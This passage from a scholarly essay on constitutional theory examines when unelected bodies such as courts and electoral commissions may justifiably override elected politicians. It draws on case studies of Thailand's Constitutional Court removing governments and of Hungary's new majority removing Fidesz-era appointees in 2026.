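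Other scholars have lengthened Ely's list of malfunctions. Gardbaum (2021), in *Comparative political process theory*, begins with cases that fall outside Ely's list. Courts have required a legislature to write a proper procedure for impeaching the president, rejected the disbanding of an anti-corruption unit, struck down a law because legislators had barely deliberated on it, and invalidated a government's suspension of parliament. The last case is from Britain, where the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in September 2019 that Boris Johnson's five-week suspension was unlawful. The judges left decisions about leaving the European Union to the House of Commons, which met again the next day.

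Rosalind Dixon's *Responsive Judicial Review* (2023) goes further than Ely. Dixon would let courts act against parties that monopolise power, and also when legislators have "blind spots" about how a law would affect some group or, through inertia, never pass a reform that most people want. These failures are real, but Ely's shorter list of failures let him say that his judges were not choosing policy. Almost any law overlooks somebody, and almost every parliament neglects something popular, so a court with Dixon's list has far more occasions to intervene and a weaker claim to be only a referee.

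Issacharoff sees this danger too. Luís Roberto Barroso, then a judge of Brazil's Supreme Court, argued that private interests had captured elected politics so thoroughly that judges might be left to represent the public. At the time, more than a third of Brazil's national legislature was under indictment for corruption. Issacharoff rejects both this conclusion and Waldron's. Corruption is a good reason to investigate politicians, but it doesn't follow that judges should set health or housing policy in their place.

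### Whether "fair" is a neutral word

The referee comparison assumes that everyone has agreed on the rules of the game. Suppose a region has 600 Blue voters and 400 Red voters, spread evenly, and must be divided into ten districts of 100. Compact districts would each contain 60 Blue voters and 40 Red, so Blue would win all ten. If officials want seats to match votes, they must concentrate Red's supporters so that Red wins four districts. If they want voters to have a real chance of changing the result, they can make eight districts evenly balanced and leave two entirely Blue. All three maps give every voter an equal vote, and each follows a reasonable idea of fairness.

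In *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019), the US Supreme Court held by five votes to four that federal courts could not decide when a map favours one party too much, because they had no neutral standard for choosing between competing ideas of fairness. Yet partisan maps are the clearest example of Ely's blocked channel. In August 2025 Texas redrew its congressional districts mid-decade with the open aim of gaining five Republican seats. The difficulty of defining a fair map should have limited how judges replaced unfair ones, but it was a poor reason to let every map stand, because people who disagree about the best map can still agree that a particular one was rigged.

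South Korea's election commission made similar choices about speech. Korean law restricted campaign material in the months before an election, and the restriction came to cover ordinary people's online videos and posts. In 2009 five of the nine constitutional judges thought this unconstitutional, but six votes were needed to strike it down, so it survived until a ruling in 2011. The commission also told President Roh Moo-hyun to stop criticising his opponents before the 2007 election, in which he was not a candidate. The Constitutional Court agreed that he had broken his duty of impartiality. According to Tushnet, the court stressed that he had spoken at large public gatherings, during working hours and within six months of the vote. American voters, by contrast, expect their president to campaign for his party.

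In India, T. N. Seshan, who headed the election commission in the 1990s, vigorously enforced a code of conduct against the parties, although it lacked the force of law. Tushnet cites the historian David Gilmartin, who connects this zeal to an old belief among educated Indians that they had a duty to tame the disorder of everyday life. Cleaner campaigns were popular, but they also reflected one class's idea of a good election.

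Critics made the same point about Ely's protection of minorities. Laurence Tribe argued in 1980 that a theory of process cannot explain why a law against Catholics differs from a law against pickpockets, unless it first says that being a Catholic is not wrong. From the left, Richard Parker, a Harvard law professor, called the focus on process alone "grossly middle of the road", as The Harvard Crimson's *Turning the Law on Its Head* reported in 1982. Tribe's objection is more damaging, because it shows that Ely's judges have to make moral judgments after all. It does much less harm to the part of the theory about blocked channels, because nobody needs a theory of justice to see that legislators should not extend their own terms.

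### Central banks and human rights commissions

Ely's argument covers fewer bodies than the label "fourth branch" does. It clearly covers electoral commissions, and also auditors, whose reports help voters decide whom to remove. It applies less clearly to anti-corruption agencies. Ministers should not investigate themselves, but voters can remove a corrupt minister unless bribes pay for the campaign or the corruption stays hidden. Tushnet defends these agencies on a broader ground, the common view that corruption at the top threatens the constitutional order by destroying public support for it.

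Ely's argument does not apply to central banks. A government that causes inflation does not stop anyone from voting against it, and inflation usually gives people good reason to do so. Issacharoff uses the independence of central bankers to explain the independence of judges, but he does not argue that voters need an independent bank to choose their rulers. The case for central banks has to rest on the need for credible promises, as it does for Majone.

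This defence covers only part of the work of human rights commissions, through the protection of minorities. Ely thought the best way to protect people without political power was to tie their fate to that of people who have it. He illustrated this with *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Maryland tax on banks without a state charter, chiefly the Bank of the United States, but said the state could still tax the bank's land along with all other land. Maryland's landowners would make sure that a tax on their own property stayed reasonable. A commission can apply the same test when it asks whether the police search one ethnic group more than others, or why prisoners receive worse medical care than everyone else. But it cannot work out from Ely's theory how much housing a state owes its citizens.

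Choosing which minorities need help is also harder than the Carolene footnote suggests. Bruce Ackerman objected in 1985 that a "discrete and insular" group is often better organised than a scattered one, because its members know one another and can vote together. Politicians may find it easiest to ignore people who are scattered and anonymous, such as the poor.

### Militant democracy

Unelected bodies that only keep political competition open have trouble with a party that intends to end it. Karl Loewenstein, a German constitutional lawyer who had fled to the United States, argued in 1937 that fascists had come to power by exploiting the tolerance of democracies. He wanted democracies to become "militant" by banning paramilitary groups and political uniforms, and if necessary parties. His chief example was the collapse of the Weimar Republic. In the words of *Resisting Democratic Backsliding*,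 its democratic constitution became "the best tool for its destruction". Kelsen had taken the opposite view in 1932, arguing that a democracy that defends itself by force against the majority is no longer a democracy.

West Germany adopted a version of Loewenstein's idea in 1949. Its Constitutional Court may ban a party that seeks to abolish the free democratic order, and it banned a neo-Nazi party in 1952 and the Communists in 1956. Only the government or a house of parliament can apply for a ban, and six of the eight judges must agree. In 2017 the court found that another neo-Nazi party pursued unconstitutional aims but refused to ban it, because it was too weak to achieve them.

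Tushnet notes the suggestion that courts in Germany and Israel have been careful to exclude only parties with small followings. Such bans affect few voters and may achieve little. Under the 2017 test, Germany may ban only a party that has some prospect of success, but as a party gains votes and the threat becomes more credible, a ban would deprive more citizens of their chosen representatives. The far-right Alternative for Germany won about 21 per cent of the vote in February 2025. The domestic intelligence agency classified it as extremist that May, then suspended the label while the party challenged it in court.

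Ely's argument supports unelected bodies because they open political channels that politicians have blocked. Under militant democracy, these bodies instead close a channel by banning a party, based on a prediction about what it would do in government. The prediction may be correct, as it would have been in Germany in 1932. But an unelected body can misuse the power to ban parties more easily than any other power, and the people it silences can't vote to correct a wrongful ban. It makes more sense to punish conduct such as political violence, which a court can establish from evidence, than to ban a party for its programme.

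### Whether the opposition's consent is enough

Khaitan suggests that guarantors need the trust of some losing parties, and one way to earn it is to let those parties help choose the members. If they do, neither side can claim that the other controls the commission. Requiring opposition consent also directly addresses the conflict of interest, since appointments need the agreement of people who would suffer if the government cheated. Pal (2019) describes independent electoral bodies as the norm among democracies, though some have constitutional status and others exist only by statute. Either kind could require opposition consent.

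However, parties are not citizens, and established parties share an interest in keeping newcomers out. Ohio once let parties keep their place on the ballot if they had won 10 per cent of the vote for governor, but required a new party to collect signatures equal to 15 per cent of the total vote by February. In 1968 George Wallace's party gathered more than enough signatures but missed the deadline. Republicans and Democrats did not object to the law, and Wallace got on the ballot only because the Supreme Court ordered it.

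Israel provides a better test, because its Central Elections Committee consists of party delegates in proportion to their seats in parliament and is chaired by a Supreme Court judge. In 2003, 2009, 2019 and 2022 the committee voted to bar Balad, a small Arab party, and each time the Supreme Court let it run. Agreement between government and opposition did not protect Balad. Consent between the main parties is therefore good evidence that a commission does not favour one of them over the other, but not that it treats outsiders fairly. Small parties would need the right to challenge its decisions in court, however few seats they hold.

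### Borrowed vocabulary

Rosalind Dixon and David Landau warn in *Abusive Constitutional Borrowing* (2021) that rulers can use the language and institutions of liberal democracy to weaken it. Ran Hirschl's review of the book in *Democratic Decay*, a 2021 journal issue, lists the four methods they describe. Sham borrowing copies the form of an institution without its substance, and selective borrowing leaves out the original's safeguards. "A-contextual" borrowing takes a device that worked in one country and uses it in another, where it does something quite different. "Anti-purposive" borrowing turns an institution against the goal it was meant to serve. Tom Ginsburg, reviewing the book in the same issue, mentions hate speech laws and gender quotas among the ideas that rulers have misused in this way. Thailand's constitutional court has dissolved popular parties in the name of protecting democracy.

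In February 2016, Bolivian voters narrowly rejected a proposal to let President Evo Morales run for a fourth term. In November 2017, the country's constitutional tribunal let him run anyway, holding that term limits violated his human right to stand for office. Although the tribunal justified its ruling in the language of political participation, it removed a constitutional limit that voters had recently chosen to keep.

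*Constitutions and Abusive Electoral Regulation* describes how electoral bodies have relied on constitutional guarantees of free and fair elections to set polls aside and exclude candidates. In some cases this has protected democracy. Westminster Foundation for Democracy's *Understanding election commissions as interdependent institutions* recounts how Pakistan's commission held the February 2024 election after the constitutional deadline and barred Imran Khan's party from using its symbol, a cricket bat. It justified the ban by saying the party had not held proper internal elections, and the Supreme Court agreed. The symbol mattered because many voters cannot read a candidate's name. Khan's candidates had to run as independents but still won more seats than any party.

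Requiring parties to be internally democratic is a good rule, as is Mexico's requirement that candidates report their spending. So we cannot tell an honest commission from an abusive one by the principle it cites. We have to ask whether it applies the rule to every party, whether the penalty fits the offence, and whether its decisions repeatedly help whoever appointed its members. Outsiders often lack the evidence to answer these questions until after several elections, which is a serious problem because the damage may be done by then.

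### When the defence holds

The defence is strongest when politicians are making a decision that determines whether voters can remove them, and their party stands to gain from the outcome. If either condition is missing, voters can still vote against them, and Waldron's objection still holds. For example, a majority that passes a tax for its own benefit also has a conflict of interest, but the people the tax harms can campaign to repeal it.

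The unelected body must also have less at stake than the politicians it overrides, which appointment does not guarantee. At a minimum, no single party should be able to choose all its members, and excluded parties should be able to appeal to someone the main parties did not choose together. Tushnet's *Institutions Protecting Democracy* (2018) uses a South African corruption inquiry to argue that such institutions need some accountability to political actors as well as independence from them. Without that accountability, a body could treat every law it disliked as a malfunction.

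The body's next step matters just as much. Taiwan's judges made the National Assembly face the voters again, and Britain's allowed a suspended parliament to resume sitting. Neither court substituted its own policy for the politicians'. Where fairness has several reasonable meanings, as it does with district maps, a body that strikes down a rigged decision should hand the new decision to someone with less at stake. If it makes that decision itself, it is governing and needs some other justification.

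Disqualification is the hardest case for this defence, because even an honest commission takes an option away from voters while claiming to protect their choice. Mexico's INE applied a reporting rule that Congress had passed before the campaign and that covered every party. Its decision is therefore much easier to defend than Pakistan's, where the penalty made a whole party hard for many of its supporters to identify. But a fine and a published account of the spending Raúl Morón had failed to report would have let the voters of Michoacán decide for themselves whether the omission mattered.

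## Thailand: unelected bodies that removed elected governments

Mexico's INE kept two candidates off the ballot, but Thailand's constitutional judges have removed whole governments. Between 2006 and 2025 they annulled two general elections, dissolved three parties that had each come first in a general election, and removed five prime ministers. All five belonged to parties linked to Thaksin Shinawatra, a telecoms billionaire who was prime minister from 2001 until a coup in 2006. Ely compared judges to referees, but the question in Thailand is whether the judges went beyond refereeing and began deciding who governs.

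### The 1997 design and its revisions

Thailand adopted its most democratic constitution in 1997, five years after soldiers shot pro-democracy protesters in Bangkok. The drafters wanted to end vote-buying and short-lived coalitions, so they strengthened the prime minister and created unelected bodies to restrain him. A Constitutional Court of 15 judges could strike down laws and remove ministers. A five-member Election Commission ran elections and could disqualify candidates who cheated, and an anti-corruption commission checked politicians' asset declarations. Voters had some indirect control over these bodies, because they elected the Senate that approved the members, and party representatives sat on the committees that chose most of the nominees.

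The Court seemed too timid in its first major test. The anti-corruption commission found that Thaksin had hidden assets, partly by registering shares in the names of his household staff. He won the 2001 election while the case was pending, and the Court then cleared him by eight votes to seven.

The army abolished the Constitutional Court when it overthrew Thaksin in September 2006. According to ConstitutionNet, an interim charter passed the Court's powers to a panel of nine senior judges. The 2007 constitution restored the Court with nine members and cut the number of politicians on its selection committee to two out of five, the speaker of the lower house and the leader of the opposition. It also let a panel that included the heads of the Court, the Election Commission and the anti-corruption commission appoint nearly half the Senate, which approved new members of those bodies.

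The 2017 constitution, which the army introduced after another coup in 2014, gave unelected bodies more power. The junta picked all 250 members of the first Senate, which approved appointments to the Constitutional Court and the other guardian institutions and, for five years, also voted on who became prime minister. Since 2024, candidates from 20 occupational groups have chosen the Senate's 200 members from among themselves. The constitution also told the Court and the other guardians to write a code of ethics covering ministers and members of parliament, and made a serious breach grounds for removing a minister.

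### From petition to ruling

The Court cannot open a case itself. A tenth of the members of either house can petition for a minister's removal, and the Election Commission can ask the Court to dissolve a party. Citizens have narrower routes. They can complain to the Ombudsman, who may refer the matter to the Court, or petition the Court directly if they show that an official act violated their own rights. Someone who alleges an attempt to overthrow the system of government must first ask the Attorney General to act.

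These rules filter out many cases before the judges reach the merits. In February 2026 the Court refused two citizens' petitions against Prime Minister Anutin Charnvirakul. It told one petitioner that only designated authorities could bring an ethics case, according to Thai Examiner (2026). The other alleged that Anutin, as interior minister, had let aircraft use a public road near his family's resort. But 36 senators had been enough to start the case that ended Paetongtarn Shinawatra's government six months earlier.

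Once the judges accept a petition, they can suspend the official while they gather evidence. They call witnesses themselves and may decide a case on documents alone. The nine judges decide by majority, and each writes an opinion. The ruling cannot be appealed and binds parliament, the cabinet and all other courts.

### The main rulings

| Date | Ruling | Ground | Vote | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
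| May 2006 | Annulment of the April election | Booths that exposed ballots; too little notice | 8–6 | New election, which the coup prevented |
| May 2007 | Dissolution of Thai Rak Thai, Thaksin's party | Payments to small parties to stand in 2006 | 9–0 | Five-year political ban for 111 executives (6–3) |
| September 2008 | Removal of Samak Sundaravej | Paid work as a television cook | 9–0 | Loss of office |
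| December 2008 | Dissolution of People's Power, the successor party, and removal of Somchai Wongsawat | Vote-buying by a party executive | 9–0 | Five-year ban for executives, including Somchai |
| March 2014 | Annulment of the February election | No single day of voting nationwide | 6–3 | New election, which a coup again prevented |
| May 2014 | Removal of Yingluck Shinawatra, Thaksin's sister | Transfer of a security chief to benefit a relative | 9–0 | Loss of office, with nine ministers |
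| March 2019 | Dissolution of Thai Raksa Chart, a party allied to Thaksin | Nomination of the king's sister for prime minister | 9–0 | Ten-year ban for executives |
| February 2020 | Dissolution of Future Forward | A loan of 191 million baht from its leader | 7–2 | Ten-year ban for 16 executives |
| August 2024 | Dissolution of Move Forward, its successor | Campaign to soften the law on insulting the monarchy | 9–0 | Ten-year ban for 11 executives |
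| August 2024 | Removal of Srettha Thavisin | Appointment of a minister who had been jailed for contempt of court | 5–4 | Loss of office |
| August 2025 | Removal of Paetongtarn Shinawatra, Thaksin's daughter | Breach of ethics in a phone call with Cambodia's former leader | 6–3 | Loss of office |

The nine-judge panel that the coup-makers set up issued the 2007 ruling and applied the ban to conduct that predated the penalty. The Constitutional Court issued all the other rulings.

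Some of these rulings had respectable grounds. Vote-buying and payments to sham opponents distort elections, and when the Court removed Yingluck, the country's highest administrative court had already found the transfer of the security chief unlawful. The case of Thai Raksa Chart is the most awkward for the Court's critics. The king had publicly rebuked his sister over the nomination, and the judges argued that a royal prime minister would turn Thailand into a "ruling monarchy", as New Mandala recounts. A royal candidate might also have been impossible to criticise, since Thai law punishes insults to senior royals with up to 15 years in prison. But the Election Commission had already rejected the princess's nomination, so dissolving the whole party a little over two weeks before the vote went far beyond what the problem required.

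In the Move Forward ruling, the Court used militant democracy to defend a monarchy. The party had proposed an ordinary bill to reduce the penalties for insulting royals and limit who could bring a complaint. The Court treated the campaign as an attempt to overthrow the constitutional order. Any other party that wants to amend the law now risks being dissolved too, so voters have lost the usual means of changing it.

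The annulment of the 2014 election rewarded the people who had sabotaged it. Protesters who wanted an appointed government blocked candidates from registering and voters from reaching polling stations. The Court then annulled the whole election because voting had not taken place everywhere on the same day, although officials could have held the vote later in the affected places. When Romania's court annulled a presidential election in 2024, it at least blamed the campaign of the candidate who had benefited from the irregularities.

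By 2025 the judges were ruling on a prime minister's character. In a phone call with Hun Sen, Cambodia's former leader, Paetongtarn had called him "uncle" and seemed to describe a Thai general as an opponent, and Hun Sen published the recording. Euronews reports that the Court accepted that she had meant to defend the national interest and had not been plainly dishonest, but six judges still found a breach of ethics. Voters could have judged the call themselves, and parliament could have removed her by a vote of no confidence. The judges' ethical code gave them a power that belonged more naturally to voters and parliament.

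### Studies of the judges' votes

All five prime ministers removed came from one side of Thai politics, but that alone doesn't prove bias, since that side won most of the elections and so had more prime ministers to remove. Tonsakulrungruang and Dressel (2019) offer a better measure in *The Ties that Bind*, which finds that in high-profile cases a judge was 65 percentage points less likely to vote for the sitting government when it represented the "red shirts", the movement that supported Thaksin. The figure draws on their longer study, *Coloured Judgements?* (2019), which covers 1998 to 2016 and also finds that nominations became increasingly partisan under a formally apolitical procedure.

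They trace the bias to two changes after 2006. The 2007 constitution narrowed the range of people on the bench, and the Court deepened its ties with soldiers, officials and business leaders. It ran a course on the rule of law where judges lectured to these groups, and three of the four most recent appointees in 2019 had taken it. The junta also extended several judges' terms, and the average time on the bench rose from 3.6 years to 8.4 years by 2019.

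Some of the 65-point gap may reflect the cases rather than the judges. If red-shirt governments broke the rules more often, or if their enemies brought stronger petitions, even impartial judges would have ruled against them more. But this is unlikely to explain the whole gap, given how the judges treated Prayut Chan-o-cha, who led the 2014 coup and was prime minister until 2023. In Samak's case they used a broad dictionary meaning of "employee" to cover his work presenting a cooking programme. In 2020 they unanimously let Prayut keep living in army housing years after he had retired, because the army's rules allowed it. Two years later six of the nine held that the eight-year limit on his time in office ran from 2017, when the constitution took effect, rather than 2014, when he became prime minister. Each ruling was arguable, but together they suggest that the judges interpreted the rules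 much more generously for Prayut than for Samak.

The Court has some defenders. *Patterns of Judicial Behavior in the Thai Constitutional Court, 2008-2014* (2016) found some evidence that judges' dissent was related to how far decisions favoured the constitution and the administration, and it reached a more positive conclusion than earlier work. But studying dissent cannot reveal a bias that all the judges share, and the Court was unanimous when it removed Samak and Yingluck. The Court's acquittals are better evidence in its favour. In January 2026 it cleared two former members of Paetongtarn's cabinet whom senators had accused of abusing their power, according to Thai Examiner's *Former ministers cleared over roles in Department of Special Investigation* (2026). It also cleared Pita Limjaroenrat, Move Forward's leader, of illegally owning media shares, although six months earlier it had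 suspended him from parliament during the vote for prime minister.

### Mérieau's deep state

The legal scholar Eugénie Mérieau traces the problem to well before the 2006 coup. In *Thailand's Deep State, Royal Power and the Constitutional Court (1997–2015)*, Mérieau (2016) argues that a network of soldiers, judges and senior officials, which she calls the deep state, used the Court to protect itself. In her account, King Bhumibol, who reigned from 1946 to 2016, had been able to settle political crises through personal authority. His heir might lack that authority, so the network needed another arbiter that was not subject to elections. An essay in Kyoto Review describes the Court as an instrument that its designers intended from the start to protect elites against both democracy and an uncertain succession. The essay follows attempts to give the Court royal powers through Article 7 of the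 1997 constitution, which said that "constitutional practice" under the king should decide matters on which the text was silent.

This argument adds a monarch to Hirschl's theory of threatened elites, and it explains well why successive coup-makers kept a constitutional court while they abolished constitutions. It explains the Court's creation under the 1997 constitution less well. An elite that wanted a reliable surrogate for the king would hardly have let voters elect the senators who approved the Court's judges, and in 2001 the Court let Thaksin stay in office. Mérieau's later article, *Democratic Breakdown through Lawfare by Constitutional Courts* (2022), describes the Court's official purpose in 1997 as guarding democracy against populism, corruption and authoritarianism. Reformers and royalists quite possibly supported the same institution for different reasons, and the coups determined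 whose reasons prevailed.

### What dissolution did to the progressive parties

Future Forward, a party that wanted to curb the army's political power, first ran for election in 2019. The Court has since dissolved it and its successor, and a third party now carries on their programme.

| Party | Election | Party votes | Seats of 500 | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future Forward | March 2019 | 6.3 million | 81 | The Court dissolved it eleven months later |
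| Move Forward | May 2023 | 14.4 million | 151 | The Senate blocked its candidate for prime minister, and the Court dissolved it in 2024 |
| People's Party | February 2026 | Roughly 10 million | About 120 | It leads the opposition |

The first dissolution did not destroy support for the programme, whose vote more than doubled between 2019 and 2023. The rise somewhat overstates the change, because in 2019 each voter had one ballot that counted for both a local candidate and a party, while in 2023 people could vote for a party separately. Thai Raksa Chart's earlier dissolution may even have helped Future Forward, because it left Thai Raksa Chart's supporters needing another party in about a hundred constituencies where its larger ally was not standing.

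Dissolution did more damage in parliament than among voters. Some of Future Forward's members joined government parties rather than its successor, and each ban removed a generation of leaders. It is much less certain that the second dissolution caused the People's Party's fall in votes in 2026. Anutin campaigned as a nationalist after the fighting on the Cambodian border, and the People's Party had helped make him prime minister in September 2025 in return for an early election, which may have driven away supporters. Thaksin's movement also had parties dissolved twice, and it won the next election each time, in 2007 and 2011. Repeated bans seem to be quite effective at changing who governs Thailand but poor at changing what Thais want.

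### The 2026 election and the Senate

Anutin's conservative party, Bhumjaithai, won the election of 8 February 2026 and formed a coalition with more than 290 of the 500 seats. Officials had printed barcodes and QR codes on the ballots to prevent forgery. The Ombudsman received 22 complaints that the codes could reveal how people had voted, and in March the Court accepted his petition. It heard five witnesses and sent two judges to inspect the stored ballots and stubs, according to IANS's *Thailand's constitutional court to rule on validity of Feb election ballots* (2026).

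On 28 September it dismissed the petition. The judges accepted that the barcodes on party ballots could identify voters, as The Business Times' *Thai PM Anutin survives court ruling on election ballots* reports, but said matching the ballots, stubs and electoral rolls would be difficult. They found no intention to trace anyone and advised the commission not to use such codes again.

Critics can reasonably compare this with 2006, when the arrangement of polling booths was one of the grounds for annulling an election that Thaksin's party had won. But a badly placed booth can expose a vote to anyone standing behind it, whereas the codes were useful only to somebody with access to records that officials kept apart. Annulling nearly 38 million votes over a theoretical risk would have been worse than letting the result stand. The ruling was probably right, but it is weak evidence that the court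 is impartial, because a court biased toward conservatives would also have upheld a conservative victory.

The selection of the Senate in June 2024 raises a more serious doubt. The constitution forbids parties to influence senators, yet more than 140 of the 200 became known as the "blue faction", after Bhumjaithai's colour. Investigators gathered alleged voting lists, phone records and financial data, and an inquiry panel recommended action against 229 people in 2025. Anutin and other party figures deny involvement. A second panel voted five to two in March 2026 to clear everyone (Thai Examiner, *Election Commission to decide finally on 2024 Senate allegations*, 2026).

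In September, the Election Commission took a position between those of the two panels. It referred 77 people to the Supreme Court, including 26 sitting senators, but no party executives or members of parliament. Its chairman, Narong Klanwarin, said the evidence against the politicians was not credible enough and their finances showed nothing irregular, according to The Thaiger's *Election Commission refers 77 people in Senate election probe*.

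The Senate approves the election commissioners, so some of them were judging senators who had approved them. The commission again divided five to two. Lohatepanont (2026) notes in *Bhumjaithai Avoids Court in Senate Collusion Case* that the previous Senate, which the junta had chosen, appointed both dissenters, while the current one appointed four of the five in the majority. This suggests that appointments influenced the votes, but it is far from proof. If two of the seven had dissented at random, there would still have been a one in seven chance that both were among the three earlier appointees.

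In November, after the Supreme Court agreed to review some senators' eligibility, the commission asked the Constitutional Court to declare the commission's decisions on the matter final. The same two commissioners objected, according to a Thai-language report by The Thaiger. The Constitutional Court unanimously refused, saying it could not interfere in cases before the Supreme Court, according to a Thai report on HeadTopics. These institutions therefore sometimes check one another, even when the result could embarrass senators who will approve the next judges.

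### Independence, appointment or breadth of powers

Protection from dismissal alone does not explain why the Court's later judges became rulers. The judges of 1998 to 2006 also had long fixed terms, yet in their most important case they kept the election's winner in office. The later judges were hardly independent of the army, which had let them stay beyond their terms. Tonsakulrungruang and Dressel observe that safeguards meant to insulate judges from political oversight became means of influencing them informally. Letting a prime minister dismiss the judges would only have given that control to someone else.

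Appointment is a more convincing explanation for whom the Court acts against, but comparing the periods before and after 2007 cannot establish it, because the new constitution changed both the judges' selection and their powers, soon after a coup and during a bitter political conflict. A cleaner test would compare the votes of judges who sat on the same case but were approved by different Senates. The facts and the law would be the same for both groups, so a difference in their votes that persisted over many cases would point to appointment. The Election Commission's vote allowed a comparison of this kind, but the sample was far too small. More comparisons will become possible on the Court as the current Senate approves replacements for judges from the junta's time.

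South Korea's constitutional court has powers nearly as drastic as those of the Thai court, yet few people accuse it of ruling the country. It removed presidents in 2017 and 2025, both times unanimously, and dissolved a small left-wing party in 2014. But it can try a president only if two thirds of the elected National Assembly vote to impeach, and the president, the Assembly and the chief justice each nominate a third of the judges. In Thailand, 20 senators whom no ordinary voter chose can start a case against a prime minister, and five judges can decide it under a code that the guardian institutions wrote. South Korea's army has also not staged a coup since the country became a democracy in the late 1980s, so the comparison cannot show that better rules would have been enough in Thailand.

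Broad powers also increase the incentive to capture a court. In Thailand, a Senate majority brings influence over bodies that can disqualify a rival or end a government. Narrowing those powers would reduce both that incentive and the damage a captured court can do. The ethics clause is the obvious provision to narrow first, since parliament can already dismiss a prime minister it no longer trusts.

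About 60 per cent of voters in a referendum held alongside the February election supported replacing the 2017 constitution. But any amendment needs the consent of at least a third of the senators, who would be giving up their power to choose the members of guarantor institutions.

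## When a new majority inherits its predecessor's appointees: Hungary

In Hungary's election of 12 April 2026, Tisza, a new centre-right party led by Péter Magyar, ended sixteen years of rule by Viktor Orbán's Fidesz. It won 141 of the 199 seats in parliament with 53 per cent of the vote, according to ConstitutionNet's *Out of Illiberal Christian Democracy*. Two thirds of the seats are enough to amend the Fundamental Law, Hungary's constitution. Fidesz had won two thirds in 2010 with almost the same share of the vote, and had used them to put its own appointees in the bodies that were supposed to check it. Tisza could either govern under those appointees or use its own two-thirds majority to remove them without anyone else's consent.

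### How Fidesz filled the bodies after 2010

Before 2010 every party in parliament had one seat on the committee that nominated constitutional judges, so a governing party needed support from others. Fidesz gave the parties seats in proportion to their strength, which let it nominate alone. When the Court annulled a retroactive 98 per cent tax on severance payments, parliament barred it from reviewing most tax and budget laws. In 2011 parliament enlarged the Court from eleven judges to fifteen and lengthened their terms from nine years to twelve. By 2013 most of the judges were Fidesz's choices. The constitution still required two thirds of parliament to elect a judge, but Fidesz had to compromise only when it lacked the votes, as in 2016, when it filled four seats by agreement with a small green party.

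Péter Polt, a former Fidesz member, became prosecutor general in December 2010 for a nine-year term. He could stay on after it expired until two thirds of parliament agreed on a successor. Critics accused him of letting corruption cases against people close to the government lapse, including one over street-lighting contracts won by a firm that Orbán's son-in-law had part-owned. László Domokos went straight from being a Fidesz MP to a twelve-year term as head of the State Audit Office. Months before the 2018 election, his office imposed a heavy fine on Jobbik, then the strongest opposition party. Fidesz also nominated all five members of a new media council, for nine years each.

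Parliament cut the retirement age for judges in the ordinary courts from 70 to 62 from January 2012, which forced out about a tenth of them within a year, including many senior judges. It also ended the term of András Baka, president of the Supreme Court, three and a half years early. It renamed the court the Kúria and required its head to have served at least five years as a judge in Hungary, which excluded Baka, who had spent seventeen years at the European Court of Human Rights. In 2016 the European Court found that his term had been ended because he criticized the government, as East Journal's *Chi è András Baka, il nuovo presidente scelto da Péter Magyar* recounts.

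### Tisza's removals

Magyar demanded that eight senior officials leave office. *Kiállás Sulyok Tamás és a demokrácia mellett* (2026), an article in the pro-Fidesz daily Magyar Nemzet, lists them as President Tamás Sulyok and the heads of the Constitutional Court, the Kúria, the prosecution service, the audit office and the media, competition and data-protection authorities.

The list omits Mihály Varga, Orbán's former finance minister, who became governor of the central bank in 2025 and whom Magyar left in place. Varga's ties to Fidesz were about as close as those of the others. But EU law, which a two-thirds majority in the Hungarian parliament cannot amend, allows a member state to dismiss its central bank governor only for serious misconduct or inability to do the job, and lets the governor appeal to the EU's Court of Justice.

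Sulyok had less protection. Hungary's president has few powers, but he can send a bill to the Constitutional Court before signing it, and he nominates the prosecutor general. Sulyok had presided over the Court before Fidesz's majority made him president in 2024. He refused to resign. The Washington Examiner's *Hungary changes constitution to ban Viktor Orban reelection* quotes his statement that "neither democracy nor the rule of law can be based on threats."

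On 13 July parliament passed the Seventeenth Amendment by 139 votes to 6, with Fidesz boycotting the session, according to bne IntelliNews' *Hungarian MPs push through constitutional amendment removing President Tamas Sulyok* (2026). The amendment ended President Sulyok's term on the day after it took effect. He signed it despite his objections and left office within a week.

The same amendment restored an age limit of 70 for constitutional judges. Polt, who had moved from the prosecution service to the presidency of the Court in 2025, had to leave on 1 September with three colleagues. A fifth judge, the former Fidesz defence minister Csaba Hende, had already left in July. According to ma.hu's *Lejárt az Alkotmánybíróság elnökének és három alkotmánybírónak a megbízatása* (2026), this was because constitutional judges must be eligible for parliament, and the amendment makes anyone who has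 sat there for twelve years ineligible.

Tisza moved more slowly elsewhere. The head of the media authority lost his post in June and the prosecutor general resigned in July, but the heads of the Kúria, the national judicial office, the audit office and the competition authority were still in place on 9 October, as Molnár (2026) reported in *Magyar Péter továbbra is le akarja váltani az Orbán-rendszer idején kinevezett közjogi*. For the Kúria and the judicial office, the amendment lets judges start a recall, according to Világgazdaság's *Sulyok Tamás után ők lehetnek Magyar Péter következő célpontjai* (2026). That is a better method because it doesn't leave the first step to the politicians who want the removal.

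Fidesz asked the Constitutional Court to annul the amendment. The Court refused in August, holding that the petition really sought a review of the amendment's content, which it may not conduct (Verfassungsblog's *The Constitutional Court Rejects the Challenges*, 2026). Fidesz had written the ban on such reviews into the Fundamental Law in 2013. Polt was among those who thought the Court could hear the challenge, according to 444's *Lezárult a NER újabb fejezete* (2026), although his own seat depended on the answer.

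### The two retirement ages

Fidesz and Tisza both used an age limit to remove sitting judges.

| | Fidesz, 2012 | Tisza, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to leave | About a tenth of the judges in the ordinary courts | Four of the fifteen constitutional judges |
| The change | From 70 to 62 | From no limit to 70, the rule until 2013 |
| Notice | At least seven months | Seven weeks |
| Official reason | One retirement age across public service, and room for younger judges | Restoring the Court's independence |
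| Who controlled the replacements | The head of a new judicial office, whom Fidesz had chosen | Tisza's two thirds in parliament |
| Legal outcome | The Constitutional Court annulled it, and the EU's Court of Justice found age discrimination | The Constitutional Court declined to review it |

The best argument for Tisza's limit is that it restores the old one. The Court had an age limit of 70 from its creation, and Fidesz abolished it in 2013 for judges already in office. In its official reasons, quoted by ma.hu, the government says Fidesz did so because several judges it had chosen alone would otherwise have reached 70 before finishing their terms. Later appointments make this plausible. All four judges who left in September were at least 67 when they joined the Court, and under the old rule they would all have left by the end of 2025. Polt turned 70 in the year he took his seat, and his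 term would have run until 2037.

But Tisza, like Fidesz, applied the new limit to people already serving legally guaranteed terms, and it gave them less notice. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice accepted that Hungary could want a uniform retirement age, but objected that it had changed the age too abruptly for Hungarian judges to prepare. Hungary then settled on 65, phased in over ten years. Tisza could have applied its limit only to new appointees, but then Polt would have presided over the Constitutional Court throughout Tisza's first term. Phasing the limit in over a year or two would have been easier to defend.

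### Restoration or repetition

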